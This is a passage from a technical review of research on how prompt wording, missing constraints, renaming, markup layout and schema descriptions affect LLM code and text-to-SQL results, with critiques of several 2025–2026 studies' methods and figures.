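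Another model judged whether each edit did what it should, and three researchers checked a sample of 100. Edits that made the wording vaguer or added formatting noise almost always passed, but only 85% of the constraint removals on LiveCodeBench and 89% on HumanEval removed one requirement and changed nothing else. Every model then answered each prompt once at temperature 0. The table gives the average change in pass@1 across the ten models, in percentage points.

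| Edit | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Removed constraint | −11.8 | −0.9 |
| Vaguer words | −7.1 | −0.2 |
| Formatting noise | −1.1 | −0.4 |

Akli and colleagues report a change of −1.5 for formatting noise on HumanEval, but their ten results average −1.1. Removing a constraint from HumanEval lowered every model's score by between 7.9 and 15.3 points. GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 started above 95% and still lost 9.7 points each, so being a stronger model offered little protection. On LiveCodeBench, the largest loss was 4.0 points, for GPT-5-mini, and two of the weaker models gained slightly.

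Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026), in *Defective Task Descriptions in LLM-Based Code Generation*, applied the same edits to MBPP, a set of beginners' exercises described in a sentence or two. Removing a constraint lowered scores by 5.1 to 10.8 points, and using vaguer words lowered them by 1.5 to 3.2. Scores fell less than on HumanEval, possibly because some MBPP descriptions were already incomplete. The researchers trained a small classifier to spot defective prompts, and it flagged 33 of 197 original MBPP descriptions. When they inspected those 33, they agreed that 24 lacked a requirement. For example, one task is to find the peak element of an array, but the description doesn't specify whether the answer is the element's value or its position.

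### Saying the same thing twice

Akli and colleagues attribute the gap between the benchmarks to redundancy. A LiveCodeBench prompt often states a requirement in several places, so deleting one statement of it leaves the others. One problem asks for the smallest possible sum of an array of n distinct positive integers in which no two different elements add up to k. The edited prompt drops the words "distinct positive", but one of the samples still gives the answer 3 for n = 2 and k = 6. A careful reader can recover both conditions from this sample, because 1 and 1 would give a smaller sum if the numbers could repeat, and there would be no smallest sum if they could be negative.

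The researchers also measured attention weights, which determine how much a model's calculation for one token draws on each earlier token. They used the weights of the prompt's last token in the model's last layer. On HumanEval, 60% to 86% of the weight fell on the description. On LiveCodeBench, 30% to 50% fell on the formats and samples, which the edits mostly left intact. This fits the redundancy account but only weakly supports it, since a high weight on the samples does not show that the code depends on them. Deleting the samples along with the constraint would have tested the account directly.

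The models also started with a higher average pass@1 on HumanEval (73%) than on LiveCodeBench (24%), so their scores had further to fall. This explains only part of the gap. If the LiveCodeBench score had dropped by the same fraction as the HumanEval score when a constraint was removed, it would have fallen by 3.9 points instead of 0.9.

The results for individual programs are more complicated. Akli and colleagues counted how many tasks each model passed before an edit but failed after it, and how many it failed before but passed after. The next table compares the averages of these counts with the number of tasks that the models originally passed and failed.

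| Edit | Benchmark | Working programs that broke | Failing programs that became correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaguer words | HumanEval | 19.5 of 120 (16%) | 7.9 of 44 (18%) |
| Vaguer words | LiveCodeBench | 43.0 of 258 (17%) | 41.1 of 797 (5%) |
| Removed constraint | HumanEval | 24.0 of 120 (20%) | 4.7 of 44 (11%) |
| Removed constraint | LiveCodeBench | 38.7 of 258 (15%) | 29.4 of 797 (4%) |

Vaguer words broke working programs equally often on both benchmarks. LiveCodeBench's average barely moved because a small fraction of its roughly 800 failing tasks per model became correct, offsetting the losses. The long prompts therefore mostly prevented a one-sided loss rather than keeping the models' results stable.

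An edit that neither adds nor removes information should repair about as many programs as it breaks, just as run-to-run noise does. Vaguer wording on LiveCodeBench came close to this, breaking 43 programs and repairing 41. The net loss, programs broken minus programs repaired, is therefore a better measure of lost information than the number broken. Removing a constraint caused a net loss of 19 tasks per model on HumanEval, or 16% of the previously working programs, and 9 on LiveCodeBench, or under 4%.

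A retest on other models found a small but consistent loss on LiveCodeBench. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B on under-specified versions of the same benchmarks, at temperature 0.8. Pass@1 fell by 5.0 to 12.7 points on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests, and by 2.3 to 2.9 points on LiveCodeBench. The retest used only the 182 LiveCodeBench problems published after 1 January 2025, when the models' training data ends. Akli and colleagues used 1,055 problems, so GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 may have been trained on many of them, and some of their apparent robustness may come from recalling solutions.

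### Paraphrase and renaming

The edit that made the wording vaguer changed both the docstrings and the function names. To separate the two effects, Akli and colleagues reran HumanEval with the new docstrings and the original function names. Averaged over the ten models, the new docstrings lowered scores by 3.9 points, and the new function names lowered them by another 3.2.

The effects varied widely between models. StarCoder2-15B lost 11.0 points with new sentences and a further 0.6 with new names. Claude Sonnet 4 gained 0.6 points with new sentences, then lost 7.3 with new names. The published row for DeepSeek-Coder-33B is wrong. The model scored 72.0% on the original prompts, 73.2% with new sentences and 68.3% with new names as well, so it gained 1.2 points and then lost 4.9. The paper reports a loss of 3.7 and a gain of 1.2. The averages above use the corrected figures.

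Akli and colleagues suggest that models use the function name as a key to a solution they remember. Whether the results support this depends on how the tests called the renamed functions. HumanEval's tests normally call a function by its original name, so a correct `place_between` would fail a test that calls `intersperse`. The researchers report that they left the test code untouched and do not explain how it called the renamed functions. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B did no worse after renaming, which would be odd if the tests rejected every new name. But Claude Sonnet 4's loss was 12 tasks, and a naming mismatch on a few prompts could account for much of it.

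Grading by name can mislead researchers when the task description omits the names. *ALIAS* (Bisharat, Nazari et al., 2026) gave every identifier a new random name in 111 tasks in TLA+, a language for describing how concurrent systems behave. The share of correct answers fell from 28% to 18% for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 9% to 7% for GPT-5. Such a drop would usually be read as evidence of memorisation, but the grading caused most of it. The file that checks an answer looks for properties by exact name, and in 78 of the tasks it listed at least one name that the description never mentioned. A model can guess a conventional name such as `TypeOK`, but not a random replacement such as `Octvcq`. Grading by behaviour instead reduced the drop to about 3 percentage points for Opus 4.8 and to zero for GPT-5.

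They also trained each of two open models on half of the tasks, to know which tasks each model had seen. On unseen tasks, renaming still lowered Qwen2.5-Coder-14B's score by 4.9 points and Gemma 4 31B's by 1.3. Unfamiliar names therefore make a task somewhat harder even when there is no solution to remember. Akli and colleagues replaced names with meaningful but vaguer ones, which probably does less harm than random strings, but the 3.2-point drop they found could still come from memorization, grading or the loss of a useful hint.

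### Constraints that mislead

On LiveCodeBench, removing a constraint from the task description turned about 29 failing programs per model into correct ones. Akli and colleagues argue that this happens because some constraints push a model towards the wrong algorithm.

Their main example is a network of N cities with exactly one route between any two of them. The task is to find the length of the shortest trip that visits every city. Walking every road there and back gives a trip of twice the total road length. But the traveller need not return to the start, so the right answer is twice the total minus the longest route between any two cities. If three roads of length 2, 3 and 4 meet in one city, the total is 9 and the longest route is 3 + 4 = 7, so the answer is 2 × 9 − 7 = 11.

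Given the original prompt, the model subtracted the longest single road instead of the longest route and got 18 − 4 = 14. After the edit removed the line limiting road lengths to 10⁹, the model searched for the longest route and got 11. According to Akli and colleagues, the limit and a nearby overflow warning had steered the model toward large numbers and a shortcut that tracks the largest one.

Another problem involves exchanging one country's currency for the next country's. The model worked backwards from the last country and missed the gains that carry down the chain. When the prompt used "resources" and "entities" instead, the model worked forwards and passed. The researchers think the word "currency" suggests working backwards, as a trader might.

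These explanations are plausible, but similar ones could be given for almost any pair of programs. The researchers knew which program had passed when they looked for a cause, and they classified only the programs that an edit had repaired. The tests executed an average of 91% of the lines in the repaired code, which rules out weak tests, but the repairs could still be due to luck. In the road example, the edit deleted the limit but should have left the overflow warning in place, so one of the two supposed cues remained. The original prompt also contained a sample that the wrong formula fails.

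Akli and colleagues assigned causes to Claude Sonnet 4's 54 repairs after a removed constraint. The most common cause, in 39% of cases, was unrelated to the algorithm: the earlier program had read its input in the wrong format, and the new attempt read it correctly. They found no causal link in 7% of the cases and attributed those to random variation. Without a rerun of the unchanged prompts, nobody can say how many of the other repairs would have happened anyway. They assume that a rerun at temperature 0 would be identical, but the output of hosted models such as Claude Sonnet 4 can vary even at that setting.

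The study's best argument that some constraints are misleading is agreement between models, since removing a misleading constraint should help several of them on the same task. On LiveCodeBench, 69 tasks went from fail to pass in two or more of the ten models with vaguer wording, and 27 did after a constraint was removed.

Akli and colleagues do not compare these numbers with chance, but a rough calculation is possible. With vaguer words, the average model had 41.1 tasks go from fail to pass, so the chance for any one task is p = 41.1/1055 = 0.039. If the ten models changed independently, and every task were equally likely to change, the chance that at least two of them improve on a given task would be

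1 − (1 − p)^10 − 10p(1 − p)^9 = 0.055

Over 1,055 tasks, that makes about 59, and the study found 69. For removed constraints, the same formula gives about 32, and the study found 27.

The assumption that all tasks are equally likely to change is unrealistic, and it affects the result. Some tasks are so easy or so hard that small edits don't change the outcome, so the changes are concentrated in the rest. If vaguer words could change the outcome on only half of the tasks, and on the same half for every model, chance alone would produce about 95 shared improvements. The results are similar for improvements shared by three or more models. The study found 15 with vaguer words, while the formula gives about 6 if all tasks can change and 20 if only half can. However, different tasks are difficult for strong and weak models, which would reduce the overlap. The agreement between models is thus no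 greater than one would expect if the edits changed the outcomes of borderline tasks at random.

On the same 69 tasks, the vaguer version led to a failing program 50 times where the original wording had led to a working one. An average group of 69 tasks would have had about 28 such losses. They would be rare if the original wording were misleading models. These look like borderline tasks on which any edit can change the outcome in either direction. A few may contain a misleading phrase, but the study's results are not enough to tell which.

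The score table lists GPT-5-mini where the table of individual changes lists GPT-4o-mini. The GPT-4o-mini label is almost certainly a mistake, because the counts under it match GPT-5-mini's score changes to within about 0.2 points.

### When the models ignore the edit

*Small Edits, Big Consequences* (Ismailov and Asanova, 2025) found that removing a constraint from the task description often didn't lower models' scores, even though the prompt no longer specified everything the tests required. The researchers took 50 LeetCode problems, deleted the examples and constraints, and then damaged the remaining description in up to ten cumulative steps. They always ran the original tests, so a pass meant that the model had solved the original problem, whatever the damaged prompt asked for.

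In the deletion experiment, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash still passed 85% of the time with 90% of the prompt deleted, about as often as with the full text. The deleted share may have been smaller, because the methods section describes each step as deleting 10% of the remaining tokens, which would leave 35% of the text after ten steps. Either way, the deletions removed far more than one constraint.

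The prompt still included the starter code, with its descriptive function name. When Ismailov and Asanova replaced that name with the neutral `solved`, the median pass rate after the heaviest deletion fell to 65%. A descriptive name can convey most of a well-known problem in a few words, and a model that has seen the problem can fill in the rest.

The same habit is harmful when an edit changes the task. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 altered one pivotal word at a time, for example by turning a maximum into a minimum. With the function name in place, 46% of the programs still passed the original tests, which suggests that at most 54% had reacted to the change. Some of these may have been wrong for other reasons, since the models failed 8% to 15% of the problems even with the original text. A few of the 46% may have been right, if the altered problem had the same answers on those tests.

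One problem asks for the number of segments in a string, where a segment is a run of non-space characters. The researchers replaced "characters" with increasingly obscure terms, ending with "morphemes", the smallest meaningful parts of words. All six models in that experiment still split the string at its spaces. Models with built-in reasoning were no better at noticing such substitutions, although their pass rate on the original tests was 4 points higher than that of their counterparts without it.

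Memorisation explains this pattern well, and two studies show recall directly. Project Euler is a website of mathematical puzzles, each with a single number as its answer. *An Empirical Evaluation of Cost-Efficient Large Language Models on Algorithmic Programming Tasks* (2026) examined programs that only returned a fixed number. That number matched the published answer 44.3% of the time for the first 100 puzzles, but only 0.1% from puzzle 401 onwards. In *E2E-SWE* (2026), models tried to rebuild 186 public software projects from a specification. In 30 tasks, more than half of the 12-token sequences in Claude Fable 5's code also appeared in the original project, and in 13 tasks more than three-quarters did. Even with that much overlap, the rebuilt project often failed its tests.

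Researchers disagree about whether a change in performance after an edit points to memorisation. *Learned or Memorized?* (2026) treats a large change as a possible sign of it, while Ismailov and Asanova see it in the lack of change. Both can be right, because a model that has memorised a solution keeps its score when the edit preserves the cue that triggers recall and scores lower when the edit removes it. A sensitivity score alone therefore cannot show whether a model has memorised a benchmark.

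A drop in accuracy after renaming also has more than one possible cause. *When Names Disappear* (2025) tested models on predicting the output of code, a task in which names make no logical difference, and found that DeepSeek V3's accuracy fell from 90.0% to 69.3% when the names were ambiguous. Memorization may be part of the reason, but an ambiguous name can also confuse a model that is reading the code for the first time.

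### What beginners leave out

Beginning programmers often fail to get working code from a model. In *Substance Beats Style*, Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested whether this happens because beginners use the wrong words or because they leave out information. The data came from 80 students who had taken one programming course. Each student saw a function signature and three to five test cases, described the function in words, and could try again if the generated code failed. The model was OpenAI's code-davinci-002, now long outdated.

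To test wording, the researchers marked every mention of 12 common concepts in 953 prompts and replaced the terms one at a time with others that students use. GPT-4o mini and two sizes of Llama 3.1 then wrote 200 programs for each version. Replacing an unconventional term with the standard one never reliably improved the results. Some replacements in the other direction made them worse, mostly when the new word meant something else, such as "print" for "return" or "set" for "list".

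For the question of information, experienced teachers listed the facts a prompt needs, which the researchers call clues. For a function that totals a grocery bill, these include multiplying price by quantity and rounding to two decimal places. When a student's last prompt contained every clue, the code passed 90% of the time, and when at least one was missing, 29%. The students' last prompts gave a similar contrast on newer models:

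| Model | All clues present | A clue missing |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 16% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 46% |

This part of the study is observational, and it probably overstates the gap for two reasons. The teachers drew up the lists partly from what successful prompts contained, and students who included every clue may also have understood the problem better and described it more clearly in other ways. The students' successive attempts still suggest that missing information contributed to the failures. Many students got stuck in a loop, resubmitting small rewordings that led to the same wrong result. These students eventually succeeded 30% of the time, compared with 72% for the rest. Of the 44 attempts that escaped a loop, 33 did so by adding a clue or by adding detail to an existing one.

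Richter and Papadakis tested whether clarifying questions can recover information missing from a prompt. Whenever GPT-4.1-mini's sampled programs disagreed, the model asked a question, and a second model that knew the intended program answered as the user. This raised the pass rate on the under-specified HumanEval prompts from 71.4% to 82.9%, close to the 84.1% reached with the original prompts.

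Asking for clarification only when the programs disagree misses some incomplete descriptions, because models often settle on one wrong reading and repeat it each time the prompt is rerun. For example, an MBPP task asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes integers, decimal numbers and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned the largest number every time, but the tests require the largest integer. On HumanEval, the share of tasks on which ten GPT-4.1-mini programs all behaved alike and were all wrong rose from 3% to 11% when a requirement was missing from the description.

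### How much of a wording effect is lost information

On HumanEval, the edits by Akli and colleagues lowered scores by 20 points in total. Removing a constraint accounts for 59% of the drop, renaming functions for 16%, rewriting sentences for 20% and adding formatting noise for 5%. If a descriptive name counts as information, about three-quarters of the drop came from lost information. These shares depend on how strong each edit was, and part of the drop from renaming may be a fault of the tests.

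The vaguer-words edit is the one most studies would call a change of wording. Renaming caused 45% of its loss, and some of the other 55% probably also comes from lost information, since the edit weakened precise verbs and removed type annotations. Formatting noise is the only one of the three edits that was meant to remove nothing. It caused a loss of about one point, which a single-run experiment can't distinguish from run-to-run variation. On this evidence, at least half of the average loss that studies attribute to wording on short prompts comes from missing information.

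For individual tasks, however, vaguer wording broke about one in six working programs on both benchmarks, and on LiveCodeBench nearly as many failing programs became correct. Adding information cannot prevent all such changes. Yang, Shi and colleagues, in *What Prompts Don't Say*, found that models guess 41.1% of unstated requirements correctly, and that under-specified prompts are twice as likely to get worse when the model or the prompt changes. Stating every requirement did not consistently help, because requirements can conflict and models do not follow long lists of them reliably.

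## Layout of the input and the description of the database

A script can format the same instructions as plain paragraphs, under Markdown headings, or as fields of a JSON object without changing any requirement. Varying the layout therefore seems to test prompt sensitivity more cleanly than paraphrasing, which often omits a condition or makes it less clear. But prompts for structured code must also describe a schema, and different descriptions of the same database usually give the model different amounts of information.

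### The same prompt in different markup

In five common layouts, a short version of the singer prompt looks like this:

```
Plain text   Write one SQLite query. Who is the youngest singer?

Markdown     ## Instructions
             Write one SQLite query.
             ## Question
             Who is the youngest singer?

YAML         instructions: Write one SQLite query.
             question: Who is the youngest singer?

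JSON         {"instructions": "Write one SQLite query.",
              "question": "Who is the youngest singer?"}

XML          <instructions>Write one SQLite query.</instructions>
             <question>Who is the youngest singer?</question>
```

In early research, Sclar and colleagues (2023) found in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* that models reacted to changes in details as small as separators and capital letters. He, Rungta and colleagues (2024), in *Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?*, changed the whole layout. They put the same persona, instructions, examples, output format and request into plain text, Markdown, YAML and JSON, but not XML, and tested four OpenAI models from 2023. The table gives pass@1 on HumanEval, in percent.

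| Layout | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Turbo 16k | GPT-4 32k | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 40.2 | 37.2 | 76.2 | 82.9 |
| Markdown | 54.3 | 48.2 | 75.6 | 86.6 |
| YAML | 42.7 | 37.2 | 68.3 | 85.4 |
| JSON | 59.8 | 57.9 | 22.0 | 86.6 |

Both GPT-3.5 models solved about 20 percentage points more tasks with JSON than with plain text. GPT-4 Turbo, the newest of the four, varied by only 3.7 points, or six tasks out of 164, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.055). The two GPT-3.5 models differ mainly in how long a prompt they accept, yet their scores with the same layout are between 1.8 and 6.1 points apart, which gives a rough idea of how much of the variation could be noise.

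GPT-4 32k's sharp drop in pass@1 with JSON has little to do with programming skill. When He and colleagues read its answers, they found that it usually wrote out its reasoning and then stopped without writing any code, which the other three models did not do. A single follow-up request for the code might have recovered much of the loss, but pass@1 counts a missing program as a failure, the same as a wrong one.

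The best layout depended on the task, even for the same model. On HumanEval, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 14 points higher with Markdown than with plain text. But in another test, where models had to reconstruct an unknown Python function from five pairs of inputs and outputs, it scored 15.9 with plain text and 5.2 with Markdown.

The paper's abstract mentions variation of up to 40% in a code translation task, but the largest gap in its translation results is 15 points, between 68.1 and 83.1, or 22% of the lower score. The score measures how much the translated text overlaps with a reference, not whether the program runs.

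The templates also differ in more than markup. In the published set for extracting names from financial documents, the request to reason first comes after the output rules in the plain-text version but before them in the other three. Some of the differences in results between layouts could therefore come from the order of the instructions.

### The format of the answer

Markup also matters when the model has to produce it. Elnashar, White and Schmidt (2025), in *Prompt Engineering for Structured Data*, asked GPT-4o and unspecified versions of Claude and Gemini for data in six formats, including JSON, YAML and CSV. They generated random records of invented people, each with a name and sometimes an age, a city or an email address. A model turned these into a story, medical records or receipts, and then had to extract the original data in the requested format.

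The kind of text affected accuracy far more than the format did. All three models extracted nearly everything from the medical records and receipts in almost every format. Claude and Gemini recovered about 40% of the information in the stories in every format, and GPT-4o recovered between 20% and 40%. Overall accuracy was 85% for Claude, 78% for GPT-4o and 76% for Gemini. Format most clearly affected Gemini, whose accuracy fell below 65% when it had to put a prefix before each CSV row. JSON was among the formats that used the most tokens, and CSV used the fewest or close to it.

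Some of the errors on stories may come from the reference data. In the story that Elnashar and colleagues print, a three-year-old called dkmotp is at a carnival in London, but his reference record contains no city. A model that reasonably infers London as his city adds a field that the reference lacks.

*Format Matters* (Lepagnol, Ghannay and colleagues, 2026) found larger effects when it tested 13 open models on labelling names and other details in sentences. Switching the requested output between JSON, XML and simple key-value pairs changed the F1 score, which combines completeness and precision, by 2 to 46 points.

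Both studies test fact extraction from text, so their numbers don't carry over to programming. But in code benchmarks too, a model that produces a format unreliably will score badly in that format even if it has found the right answer.

### Three ways to describe a table

A prompt for SQL can describe the singer table in several ways. The shortest is a column list:

```
singer(singer_id, name, country, age)
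```

A CREATE TABLE statement, the SQL command that builds the table, gives more detail:

```
CREATE TABLE singer (
  singer_id INTEGER PRIMARY KEY,
  name TEXT NOT NULL,
  country TEXT,
  age INTEGER
);
```

An annotated schema adds meanings, statistics and sample values:

```
# Table: singer, performers under contract (412 rows, 4 columns)
[
(singer_id: INTEGER, primary key, Examples: 1, 2, 3),
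(name: TEXT, stage name, Nulls: 0, Distinct: 409),
(country: TEXT, country of birth, Nulls: 12, Top: US, FR, GB),
(age: INTEGER, age in years, Nulls: 31, Min/Avg/Max: 17/38/81)
]
[Foreign keys]
concert.singer_id = singer.singer_id
```

The column list gives the model little more than the names it may use. *Reliable Text-to-SQL in Resource-Constrained Settings* (Benziane and Schepler, 2026) uses this style in one prompt, which ends with the word SELECT so that the model continues a query instead of starting an explanation.

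The CREATE TABLE statement adds the type of each column, the primary key and the columns that must not be empty. Types can change which query is right. If the table stored ages as text, sorting would put "10" before "9", and the query for the youngest singer would first have to convert the ages to numbers. The statement for the concert table would also declare that its `singer_id` column refers to the singer table, which shows how to join the two tables.

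Only the annotated schema describes the data themselves. A model that sees either of the shorter descriptions will probably write `country = 'France'` when asked how many singers come from France. If the column holds two-letter codes, that query runs without an error and returns 0. The sample values show that the filter should be `country = 'FR'`. The annotated schema also shows that 31 ages are missing, so the model can tell that sorting by age in SQLite will put a singer of unknown age at the top.

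Trying another layout when a query fails to run does not solve this problem. In one of Benziane and Schepler's workflows, a program switches to a different prompt style whenever a query does not run and the model cannot repair it. This can fix a query with a misspelled column, but the query for France runs, so the program accepts its result of zero.

Kakkar, Dhir and colleagues (2026), in *RETOOLSQL*, use an annotated schema much like the one above and call the quality of the schema representation the largest factor in writing correct SQL. Annotation also lengthens the prompt. During training, *RETOOLSQL* discards prompts longer than 15,500 tokens so that no schema is silently truncated. A better score with annotations would not show that the model is sensitive to layout, because the annotated prompt contains facts that the others lack.

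### What names and comments are worth

Fitch and Kurtz (2026), in *Natural Language Access to Domain-Specific Metadata*, measured how much such facts help models query an archive of brain scans. Working with researchers who use the archive, they wrote 21 questions, such as which experiments in a study involved people over 42. Eight variants of the open Qwen3 models, with 8 to 35 billion parameters, wrote queries to answer the questions.

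The SQL prompts contained the CREATE TABLE statements, either with or without a comment on each column. The best model answered 12 of the 21 questions with comments and 9 without. All eight model variants did better with comments, by one to five questions. Some variants are compressed copies of the same model, so the eight results are not independent.

Comments mattered much more when the column names were uninformative. Fitch and Kurtz also stored the same facts in narrow tables with three columns, for the item, the attribute and its value. The best result with these tables was 11 questions with comments and 2 without.

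Their main experiment used SPARQL, and the prompt contained an ontology instead of a table schema. The ontology was a formal list of the kinds of things in the archive, their properties and the links between them. For example, the comment on the property `hasHandedness` listed its possible values: right, left, ambidextrous or unknown. This comment lets a model filter on the correct word, just as the sample values let it use the correct country code for France.

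The researchers then generated seven reduced forms of the ontology. The table shows the best result for each form.

| Form of the ontology | Questions answered, of 21 | Prompt size, tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, with comments and labels | 21 | 17,600 |
| Comments and labels removed | 17 | 7,600 |
| One line per property, with data types | 15 | 1,900 |
| One line per property, grouped by class | 14 | 1,900 |
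| One line per property | 13 | 1,700 |
| Plain list of graph links | 10 | 4,100 |
| Dictionary with generic keys | 4 | 5,700 |
| Graph with anonymous labels | 1 | 3,800 |

The paper attributes a 90-point spread, from 100% to 10%, to the representation alone, with the model and prompt held fixed. That summary does not match the results. The lowest score is one question of 21, or 5%, and each row reports the best of 96 combinations of model, system prompt and temperature, so different rows come from different models. Mixing models does not exaggerate the spread, however, because no model answered more than one question with the anonymous graph, including the model that answered all 21 with the complete ontology.

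More seriously, most of the forms remove information. The two lowest replace readable names with generic ones, but a SPARQL query has to use the names in the database. A model that sees only placeholders must guess that a property is called `hasHandedness`, so its failure is not evidence about the effect of layout. The same difficulty arose in the TLA+ tasks of Bisharat and colleagues, where the checking file required names that the description never mentioned.

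Grouping the one-line properties by class, the closest thing to a pure layout change, raised the number of correct answers by one. Removing the comments lowered it by four, and removing readable names eliminated most of the remaining correct answers. The best model answered all 21 questions correctly with each of three system prompts, so the wording of the instructions hardly mattered.

The perfect score also partly reflects how the test was built. Fitch and Kurtz developed the ontology, the instructions and the questions together, renaming properties or adding synonyms when a model went wrong. For example, they added "pseudonym" to the ontology because users said it instead of "subject ID". They warn that models may do worse on new questions. They also caution against attributing the gap between SPARQL's 21 correct answers and SQL's 12 to the languages themselves, because a program derived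 the SQL tables from the ontology and a human designer would probably have made better ones.

### The same schema in a different order

Reordering the tables or columns in a schema leaves every fact in place and cannot make the question more ambiguous. Zhou and colleagues tested this alongside paraphrase on 200 questions from Spider, a standard text-to-SQL benchmark. They looked at the form of the queries instead of the results, as follows:

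1. Ask the model for ten queries for the original input, at temperature 1.0 where the provider allows it.
2. Parse each query into a syntax tree.
3. Make the trees canonical by renaming table aliases in order of appearance and sorting conditions joined by AND. Differences in spacing and capitals also disappear.
4. Find the majority structure, the form that occurs most often among the ten.
5. Repeat this for each paraphrase or reordered schema, and check whether the majority structure is still the same.

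The table shows the share of questions for which at least one variant changed the majority structure.

| Model | Paraphrased question | Reordered schema |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 90.0% | 64.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 77.0% | 36.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 51.5% | 26.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 39.5% | 14.5% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 19.5% | 6.5% |

The study also covered Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, but both results tables show identical figures for the two models in every column. Two models would almost never agree to three decimals on every measure, so at least one row is probably a copying error, and neither should be quoted.

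These percentages depend on how many variants each question had, because every extra paraphrase is another chance for a change. The paper does not give that number. The share of individual paraphrases that changed the majority structure is lower, at 62% for GPT-5-mini and 8% for Gemini-3-Pro.

There is also no baseline from rerunning the unchanged prompt. Suppose a model counts singers with `COUNT(*)` 55% of the time and with `COUNT(singer_id)` 45% of the time. Two batches of ten from the same prompt would then have different majorities about 47% of the time, if a coin toss settles ties. With an 80/20 split, they would differ only about 4% of the time. GPT-5-mini produced the most varied queries even with a fixed input, so sampling noise probably accounts for a good part of its 90%. Paraphrasing changed more majorities than reordering did for every model, which noise alone would not explain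 if both tests used the same number of variants.

The Gemini figures have a different weakness: for some questions, the parser could read none of the ten queries. In the study's main experiment, Gemini-2.5-Flash averaged 0.62 different structures per question, and an average below one is possible only if some questions had no readable queries. This happened for at least 38% of questions with Gemini-2.5-Flash and at least 15% with Gemini-3-Pro. The paper gives no rule for comparing two inputs when neither has a readable query. Counting such pairs as unchanged would make both models look steadier than they are.

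A query with a different structure can still be correct. `COUNT(*)` and `COUNT(singer_id)` return the same numbers as long as every singer has an ID, but they count as different structures, as do queries that join the same two tables in opposite orders. On 35% of questions, GPT-5-mini got at least eight of ten queries right and used more than one structure among them. GPT-4.1-mini's queries returned the right result 75% of the time, although only 25% of those that parsed had the same structure as the reference query. Zhou and colleagues do not report accuracy on the paraphrased questions or reordered schemas, so their results show that the structure of a model's queries changes with the input, but not that the queries become less accurate.

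### Filling in a form instead of writing SQL

To reduce this variation, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5-mini describe each query as a JSON object with fixed fields, which an ordinary program then converted to SQL. For the youngest singer, the model would fill in something like this:

```
{"type": "query",
 "query": {
   "select": [{"expr": {"col": ["singer", "name"]}, "alias": null}],
   "from": {"table": "singer", "alias": null},
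   "joins": [], "where": [], "group_by": [], "having": [],
   "order_by": [{"expr": {"col": ["singer", "age"]}, "direction": "asc"}],
   "limit": 1, "distinct": false}}
```

The program turns this into

```
SELECT singer.name FROM singer ORDER BY singer.age ASC LIMIT 1;
```

and always produces the same SQL from the same form. The model chooses the tables, columns, joins and conditions, while the program takes care of the syntax.

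On the 1,034 questions of Spider's development set, with ten attempts each, execution accuracy was 0.785 with the form and 0.742 when GPT-5-mini wrote SQL directly. DIN-SQL, an older method that splits the task into several prompts, reached 0.736. Of the forms, 99.8% were valid JSON, and 95.9% of attempts produced a query that ran.

The gain of 4.3 points may not come from the JSON format alone, because the two prompts differ in other ways. The JSON prompt names Spider as the benchmark and tells the model to use only tables and columns in the schema, while the direct prompt does neither. A fairer comparison would put the same instructions in both.

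The evidence that the form makes queries more uniform is weaker. Among correct queries, the average share with the most common structure rose from 0.552 to 0.632. But a question with no correct query counts as zero in that average, so higher accuracy raises the average even if the queries are no more alike. Across all queries, correct or not, the number of different structures per question rose from 1.9 to 2.5.

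A compiler also cannot correct a model's wrong choice. When asked how many car models the USA produces, GPT-5-mini sometimes left out the join to the countries table and applied the filter to the car makers table instead. The compiler converted the form as written, and the database returned an error. The form also does not solve the problem of ties in the query for the youngest singer.

### The same data in different databases

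Reordering a schema changes how the prompt presents a database. Storing the same facts in different tables also changes the correct query. *Same Data, Different Schemas* (Kanchinadam, Menachery and Deshpande, 2026) tested whether models give the same answers from different tables that hold the same facts.

They started from an entity-relationship model, a diagram of the things in the data, their attributes and the links between them. One such model described a social media service with accounts, channels, live streams and clips. From it they built ten databases in PostgreSQL that held the same facts and differed in three kinds of design decision:

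- Subtypes, such as streamers among all accounts, can share one table with a column for the type, or have tables of their own.
- An attribute with several values, such as the video qualities of a clip, can be a list in one column or a separate table.
- A link between two things can be a column in one of their tables, or a separate table of pairs.

Each model got the CREATE TABLE statements of one database and one of 15 questions, and wrote one query. The researchers told it to return only the minimum columns, usually IDs, because otherwise the models chose such different columns that the results rarely matched. They then compared the results for every pair of databases. They repeated the experiment for a retail business, with 15 less ambiguous questions and newer versions of some models. The table shows the average share of questions on which two databases led to the same result.

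| Model family | Social media | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 81.6% | 88.7% |
| Claude | 67.8% | 82.2% |
| GPT | 43.6% | 69.3% |
| DeepSeek | 33.9% | 47.4% |

The social media tests used Gemini 3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ChatGPT 5, and the retail tests included GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Since both the models and the questions changed, the higher retail figures don't show that newer models are more consistent.

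A few differing results can lower pairwise agreement sharply. Ten databases form 45 pairs, so if nine queries return the same result and one does not, nine pairs disagree and agreement falls to 80%, which is about Gemini's 81.6%. DeepSeek's 33.9% corresponds to roughly six matching results out of ten, with the other four all different. Agreement also does not prove correctness, because a model can misread a question in the same way ten times, and Kanchinadam and colleagues had no reference answers to compare with.

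One of the questions was how many clips came from each live stream. Suppose there are three streams, with two clips from stream 1, one from stream 2 and none from stream 3. In one design, each clip has a column for its stream. With simplified names, Claude's query for that design looked like this:

```
SELECT s.id, COUNT(c.id)
FROM live_streams s LEFT JOIN clips c ON c.stream_id = s.id
GROUP BY s.id;
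```

The LEFT JOIN keeps every stream, including those without a matching clip, so the result is 2, 1 and 0. Another design stores the links in a separate table of pairs, and there Claude counted the rows of that table:

```
SELECT stream_id, COUNT(*)
FROM clip_stream_links
GROUP BY stream_id;
```

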